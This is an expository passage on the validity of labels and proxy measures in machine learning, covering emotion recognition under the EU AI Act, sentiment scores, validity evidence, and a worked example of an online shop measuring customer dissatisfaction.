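### Faces and the law

Commercial software that labels emotions from faces raises the same problem. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of research on facial expressions, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they also found that expressions of the same emotion vary a lot between cultures, situations and individuals, and that the same expression can accompany different emotions or none, as when people scowl in concentration.

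Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. Suppose a camera records 1,000 moments in an office, and the person on screen is angry in 50 of them. If people scowl in 30% of their angry moments and 10% of the others, the camera will record 15 scowls from angry people and 95 from people who aren't angry. Software that detected scowls perfectly and labeled each one as anger would be right in 15 of 110 cases, and it would miss 35 of the 50 angry moments.

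Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives reasons much like Barrett's, including that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and adds that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. Outside those settings, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk.

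The ban mostly does not cover text. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 apply the same limit to the ban. Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers stress from how an employee types, but not software that analyses only the wording. The guidelines do not bind courts. An employer who scanned staff emails for unhappiness would also still have to comply with data protection law.

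The scientific objection to inferring emotions from faces also applies to text. Outside readers often miss the emotions that writers report, and people in different cultures complain in different ways. A manager who disciplined someone over a sentiment score would be relying on a guess about that person's feelings, much as they would with a score based on the person's face.

### When the scores do track something

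Sentiment scores work well for reviews, because people write reviews to judge something. Someone who writes that they loved a film nearly always approves of it. But in political arguments, people can support the same cause by praising one side or attacking the other.

The library example shows more exactly when a score will follow opinion. Let s be the share of posts that support the campaign, a the share of supporters' posts that are negative, and b the share of opponents' posts that are negative. Then

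share of negative posts = as + b(1 − s) = b − (b − a)s.

In the first week, a third of supporters' posts and half of opponents' posts were negative. If those shares had stayed the same while support rose from 60% to 80%, negative posts would have fallen from 40% to about 37% of the total. The chart would have moved in the right direction, but by only about 3 points for a 20-point rise in support. The chart went wrong because the negative share of supporters' posts rose from a third to three-quarters when the council leader spoke. If supporters' and opponents' posts are equally likely to be negative, as they nearly were in the Kavanaugh tweets, the score contains no information about support.

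A score can also follow an outside measure because the same events affect both. In 2010, Brendan O'Connor and colleagues compared the balance of positive and negative words in tweets with American opinion polls from 2008 and 2009. Some correlations, including one with consumer confidence, were as high as 0.8. Layoffs probably made people gloomier both on Twitter and when talking to pollsters, and averaging over many days removed much of the random error in individual tweets. But any two measures that fall in a recession and rise afterwards will correlate strongly, even if they have little else in common, so a correlation of 0.8 is weaker evidence here than it may seem.

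Even a dependable correlation may not mean what the score's name implies. Companies whose reports contained more words from Loughran and McDonald's negative list had more volatile share prices over the following year, but so did companies whose reports contained more words from their positive list.

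## Checking a label against what it stands for

Researchers cannot compare a label directly with a construct they cannot observe, but they can check in other ways whether it is a reasonable stand-in. Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, describe a thought experiment they call the Oracle Test. The test is to imagine an oracle that predicts the label perfectly, then list the concerns that remain.

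Even a model that predicted perfectly which children Allegheny County will place in foster care would have limitations. Placement would still be only a proxy for severe maltreatment, and perhaps a closer one for some racial groups than for others. Hotline staff would still have to weigh things other than placement. The model would not explain why a child was at risk or show whether help would make a difference.

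Suppose an online shop sells clothes and electronics. It wants software that reads customers' messages and finds those who are dissatisfied with how the shop treated them, so that a manager can ring them. It has three candidate labels:

- the customer's score in the survey that follows each conversation, reversed so that higher means less satisfied;
- whether the customer asked for a refund within 30 days;
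- the average rating of three annotators who read the conversation and judge how dissatisfied the customer is.

A perfect predictor of refund requests would flag people who ordered a coat in three sizes and returned two, and it would miss anyone too fed up to ask for a refund. A perfect predictor of the annotators' ratings would show how a message sounds to strangers. A perfect predictor of survey scores looks better, but only one customer in five answers the survey, so the shop would know little about the rest.

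The test takes about an hour, and the five sources of bias that Guerdan and colleagues identify make a useful checklist for it. However, it reveals only the faults that the participants think of, and it doesn't measure how large those faults are.

### Seven kinds of validity evidence

Measuring the faults requires evidence, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on using language models as judges, adopts the same seven.

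| Kind of validity | Question to ask about the label |
| --- | --- |
| Face | Does it look plausible to people who know the cases? |
| Content | Does it cover everything the construct includes, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with a well-tested measure of the same construct? |
| Discriminant | Does it follow some other construct more closely than it should? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in making it? |
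| Hypothesis | Do well-supported claims about the construct hold when the label stands in for it? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when somebody acts on it? |

Checking a label's face validity, meaning whether it looks plausible, can rule the label out but can't confirm it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares this check to a statistical test, where failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. Medical costs, for example, looked like a plausible label for medical need but turned out to be a poor one.

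Content validity depends on a definition. If the shop's managers are evenly split on whether "dissatisfied" includes disliking the product, no label can cover both meanings. Jacobs and Wallach accept that people may keep disagreeing about a construct, but a project should at least state which meaning it has chosen.

Convergent evidence is only as good as the measure used for comparison. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crime, which would give a false sense of security. A new measure that matches an old one exactly is also probably unnecessary.

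One classifier shows why discriminant evidence matters. Its makers reported that it could distinguish criminals from other people by their faces with very high accuracy. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the criminals' pictures were prison mugshots, while the others came from professional networking profiles. People rarely smile in mugshots, so critics argued that the classifier had mainly learned to detect smiles. Testing it on held-out pictures from the same two sources would not have exposed this problem, but checking whether the labels tracked smiling might have.

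Predictive validity concerns whether a label predicts something else, such as whether customers labeled dissatisfied stop buying. It is easy to confuse with a model's accuracy on held-out examples, which measures how well the model predicts the label. Hypothesis validity is similar to predictive validity but tests a more substantial claim. For example, people of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health, so a good measure of status should be related to health in the same way. Income mostly is, except in groups such as students from wealthy families, who have low incomes but good health care. Such exceptions can show what a measure leaves out.

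A failed prediction can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) notes that the researchers may have specified the concept badly, measured it badly, or both.

A sound label can become less valid once decisions depend on it. Jacobs and Wallach describe how American school districts used scores based on pupils' test results to decide which teachers to keep. Some schools manipulated their scores, and teachers began to teach to the test. If the shop paid bonuses for good survey scores, its staff might start sending the survey only to cheerful customers.

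None of the seven checks is much use if the label is unreliable. The UK's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's pay over a month that began on the date of the claim. Someone with a monthly salary of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers could have discovered this by moving the start date and checking whether the calculated income stayed the same.

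### Three labels for dissatisfaction

The shop now interviews 400 randomly chosen customers for 15 minutes each, and the interviewer rates how dissatisfied each customer is. These ratings are also an indirect measure of dissatisfaction, because some people understate it on the telephone to be polite. But their errors have different causes from the errors in the three labels, so they are a useful comparison.

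The shop also records who stopped buying within six months and who had bought clothes rather than electronics. Other annotators read each customer's earlier routine messages and rate how bluntly the customer writes. The table shows the correlations, which are all invented.

| Correlation with | Survey score | Refund request | Annotator judgement | Interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same measure, repeated | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
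| Interview rating | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.50 | – |
| Stopping buying | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Buying clothes | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Blunt writing | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Based on these figures, refund requests are the worst of the three labels for dissatisfaction, and the shop should not use them. They are only weakly related to the interview ratings and to who leaves, but strongly related to buying clothes, which hardly affects dissatisfaction according to the interviews. They are also the most reliable of the three labels, so a shop that checked only reliability would have chosen them.

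The annotators' ratings have a different fault, which is that they are linked much more strongly to bluntness (0.70) than the interviews are (0.20). Some link is reasonable, since the interviews show one too, but the annotators seem to be rating manners as well as dissatisfaction. Their ratings, as they stand, therefore can't be used to compare groups of customers who write differently.

They may still be worth repairing. The correlation between the annotators' ratings and the interviews, after allowing for bluntness, is

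(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.20) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.20²)) ≈ 0.51.

So among customers whose writing is equally blunt, the annotators do detect dissatisfaction. The shop could tell the annotators to ignore tone, then collect new ratings and recalculate the table.

The survey score has the highest correlation with the interviews, at 0.65. This is better than it looks, because random error limits how strongly any two measures can correlate. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.85, even two measures of the same thing would be expected to correlate at only √(0.80 × 0.85), or about 0.82.

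But only 80 of the 400 customers had answered the survey, so the true value behind the 0.65 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.76, and it describes only people who answer surveys. Suppose the interviews showed that those 80 were more dissatisfied than the other 320 by 0.4 standard deviations. Darmon and colleagues use a common rule that treats differences below 0.1 between a sample and its population as negligible, and this difference would exceed that. Survey scores would therefore exaggerate how many customers are dissatisfied. Giving more weight to answers from the kinds of customer who seldom respond might correct some of this.

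### Training on one outcome and testing on others

A project that cannot afford interviews can often check a label against other outcomes it already records. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome cross-validation. Developers train a model to predict one proxy, then test it on several others that experts consider reasonable. Child-welfare agencies, for instance, may record confirmed abuse, new referrals, foster placements and hospital stays. Obermeyer and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

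Suppose the shop's model of refund requests has an AU-ROC of 0.88 on its own label, but 0.55 on low survey scores and 0.52 on which customers stop buying. A second model, trained on the annotators' ratings, gets 0.84 on its own label, 0.72 on low survey scores and 0.64 on which customers stop buying. Although the first model scores higher on its own label, it is close to guessing on the other two outcomes, which is a strong reason to prefer the second.

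Outcomes used to check a label shouldn't share its faults. Foster placements are a weak check on new referrals, since both depend on which families the authorities notice. Hospital stays for injuries are a better check because they depend on different people, although they also leave out children whom nobody takes to hospital.

### How wrong the label would have to be

When there is no second measure, the developer has to ask how large the label's errors would need to be to overturn a conclusion, which is called sensitivity analysis. Guerdan and colleagues cite a method by Fogliato and colleagues that does this for claims about whether a model is fair.

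Suppose the annotators mark 12% of the customers who write through the shop's app as dissatisfied, and 9% of those who write by email. Assume that they never mark a satisfied customer as dissatisfied but do miss some dissatisfied ones. Then

recorded share = true share × share of dissatisfied customers found.

If the annotators find 80% of the dissatisfied app customers, the true share of app customers who are dissatisfied is 12% / 0.80 = 15%. The true share for email would also be 15% if the annotators found only 9 / 15 = 60% of the dissatisfied email customers. This is quite possible, because people tend to write more politely in emails and these annotators are swayed by tone. The shop therefore shouldn't conclude that its app is the problem. That conclusion would be much safer if the email figure had been 3%, because the annotators would have had to miss four in five dissatisfied email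 customers for the true shares to be equal.

The calculation shows how much depends on the number of customers the annotators miss. It doesn't give that number, but it helps the shop decide whether finding it is worth the money.

### Tests with a known answer

In a synthetic test, researchers create data for which they know the right answer. Högberg and colleagues mention a study that inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to see how well software and people could find them. Other researchers, such as Peng and Jin, add errors to labels on purpose.

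Guerdan and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide what the errors look like, and that researchers testing a new method often choose the kind of error it was designed to handle. The shop could change a fifth of its labels at random and find that its model still works well, but that would offer little reassurance, because its real errors depend on the customer's tone.

A more useful test would vary only the tone of the complaints. The shop could write 100 complaints in two versions each, one blunt and one polite, with the same facts and the same stated degree of dissatisfaction. Both versions should get the same rating, so any difference would be due to tone. The test would still depend on the writers' idea of politeness, which real customers may not share.

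### Building the ground truth twice

Researchers can repeat the whole labelling process and see what changes, instead of inventing data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the first version.

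Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the best CIFAR-10 model's fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, so chance could explain only about one percentage point in either direction.

Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new test because its images were slightly harder, rather than because developers had spent years tuning their models to the old one. The later models, which had the most opportunity for such tuning, generally lost less accuracy than the earlier ones. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, the original accuracies returned almost exactly. A small difference in how people select the images can therefore change a model's accuracy by ten points.

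Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the ImageNet drop to the way researchers had matched the old and new pictures, which relied on the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed the labeled object. A share based on a few workers is partly luck, so a picture that scores well once will tend to score lower if more people look at it. Engstrom and colleagues measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, which left about 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

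The models ranked in almost the same order on the old and new tests, so the old ImageNet was a good guide to which model was better, even though it poorly predicted how often a model would be right about new photographs. Both versions used the same categories, and workers were asked the same question for each, so comparing them can't show whether the categories and the question were good choices.

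Högberg and colleagues want projects to vary such choices too and to compare a model's results on each version of the ground truth. The shop might have 500 conversations labelled twice, once under its original instructions and once with the new rule about tone. If the same model performs best on both sets of labels, the shop can choose it without settling which instructions are better. If different models perform best, the shop has to decide what it means by dissatisfaction.

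### What to document

Other people can check a label only if they know how it came about. For the shop's annotated conversations, the record should cover at least five things:

- The definer: the head of customer service, who decided that dissatisfaction with the product does not count.
- The labellers: who they were, how the shop recruited, trained and paid them, and what they could see. These annotators saw the conversation but not the customer's earlier orders.
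- The instructions: the full text, with the examples, the screen layout and the date of every change.
- The disagreement: each annotator's rating, a measure of agreement, and how the shop arrived at one label.
- The intended use: choosing which customers to ring. The shop should also rule out uses that it has not tested, such as judging its staff.

Högberg and colleagues would also state the conditions a new setting must meet before anyone reuses the data, and explain how other choices might have changed the results. They cite a collection of MRI scans whose undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. Performance dropped by 47% when researchers applied a model to newly collected scans.

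Published papers often omit basic information about how their labels were made. Geiger and colleagues examined 200 papers from 2013 to 2018, in fields from medicine to the humanities, and found 45 that appeared to have people produce new labels. Of these, 42% gave no information about who the labellers were, 49% about their instructions, and 84% about their training. Sixty-nine percent did not mention whether more than one person had labelled each example, and 89% had no link to the data. Only six papers clearly used several labellers per example, and three of those reported how well the labellers agreed.

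The sample is small and the papers are old, so the percentages may not describe current practice. A missing detail doesn't prove bad labelling either. But Geiger and colleagues took unusual care with their own labels. At least four people read every paper and discussed each disagreement, most of which arose because somebody had overlooked a sentence. They admit they were tempted to leave out their own agreement figures, which were modest, and they doubt that individual researchers will volunteer such details until journals and funders require them.

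### A protocol for text embeddings

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer audit and a set of checks called the Construct Validity Protocol. The paper covers embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent texts. Researchers often measure the distance between two embeddings and call it "novelty" or "creativity".

Such a distance mixes the concept researchers want to measure with other differences between texts. In the simplest case, some of the numbers represent the concept and the rest represent things like topic and style. The squared distance between two texts is then the squared difference in concept plus the squared difference in everything else. If two research papers differ by 1 in concept and 3 in topic, the squared distance is 1 + 9 = 10, and 90% of the supposed novelty comes from the difference in topic.

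The audit covered 17 papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed measures of social concepts. Eleven fully reported evidence of reliability, but only one did so for convergent validity, one for predictive validity and none for discriminant validity. Most of the others reported partial evidence for convergent and discriminant validity. Li, Yu and colleagues chose the papers for their influence and did not report how well independent readers would agree on these judgments, so the counts are only a rough guide.

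Their protocol begins with a written definition of the concept, a list of things that might contaminate the measure, and example texts that experts consider high, low and borderline. Researchers then design the measure to reduce that contamination. They might, for example, have a language model rewrite each text without the concept, and then subtract the new version's score from the original's. Finally, they report up to five "validity cards", which cover stability, agreement with an independent measure, contamination, differences between known groups, and prediction of later outcomes.

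The contamination card reports how well topic, length and style alone predict a measure, and whether the measure helps to predict a human label once those are known. Li, Yu and colleagues tried it on a dataset of comments with emotion labels. Their measure was a model's estimate of the probability that annotators had chosen "gratitude". Topic explained 78% of the variation in this measure, while length and style explained about 2%. Adding the measure to topic, length and style raised the AU-ROC for predicting the human label from 0.966 to 0.983.

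By the protocol's standard, 78% is a warning that the measure may be tracking topic. But the "topic" features came from the words in the comments, and the highest-scoring comments included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!". People express gratitude with those words, so it isn't clear that they contaminate the measure. Separating a concept from its contaminants is often the hard part, and the card works only if researchers can do it beforehand.

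The example also used the annotators' label as the standard, so it can't show whether the writers felt grateful. The measure wrongly gave a high score to one comment that thanked somebody sarcastically and called them ungrateful. Li, Yu and colleagues ran only two of the five cards and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the protocol from start to finish. The definition, the borderline examples and the habit of looking for contaminants seem worth adopting now, but it is too early to treat a full set of cards as proof that a measure is valid.

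### Which checks are worth the cost

Jacobs and Wallach concede that checking reliability and validity can take a lot of time. A small team that can't run every check described here doesn't have to, because the cheapest ones can reject some labels before the team pays for the expensive ones. The table ranks the checks for the shop, with rough costs.

| Check | Cost | What it is likely to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
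| Oracle Test | An hour's meeting | A label that means something else |
| Sensitivity analysis | A few hours | A conclusion that modest errors would reverse |
| Documentation | A day, if begun early | Unclear definitions and unsuitable later uses |
| Correlations with existing records | A day or two | A label that follows something irrelevant |
| Training on one label, testing on others | Several days | A label that predicts little besides itself |
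| Labelling 500 conversations again | About 12 hours of annotators' time, plus analysis | Effects of the instructions |
| Interviewing 400 customers | 100 hours, plus analysis | Faults that all the existing labels share, and people whom the survey misses |

The shop could have rejected refund requests as a label without interviewing anyone. The Oracle Test raises the problem of coats bought in three sizes, and the sales records show that refund requests depend heavily on whether people bought clothes. The bias in the survey takes more work to find, because the shop has no scores from the people who didn't answer.

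Darmon and colleagues describe six projects at Meta in detail, and in two of them every candidate proxy failed the checks. In one of those two, the result stopped the company from using a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes. Six projects that a company chose to describe can't show how often checks are worth the effort, but they show that all of a project's plausible labels can turn out to be poor.

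How far to go down the list depends on what the label will be used for. If the shop's classifier only decides which messages a manager reads first, and the manager reads them all by evening, a mistake makes a customer wait a few hours and the interviews are probably not worth doing. If the shop wants to dismiss staff whose customers seem dissatisfied, 100 hours of interviews are well worth doing, and the results may well show that it shouldn't use the classifier for that purpose.
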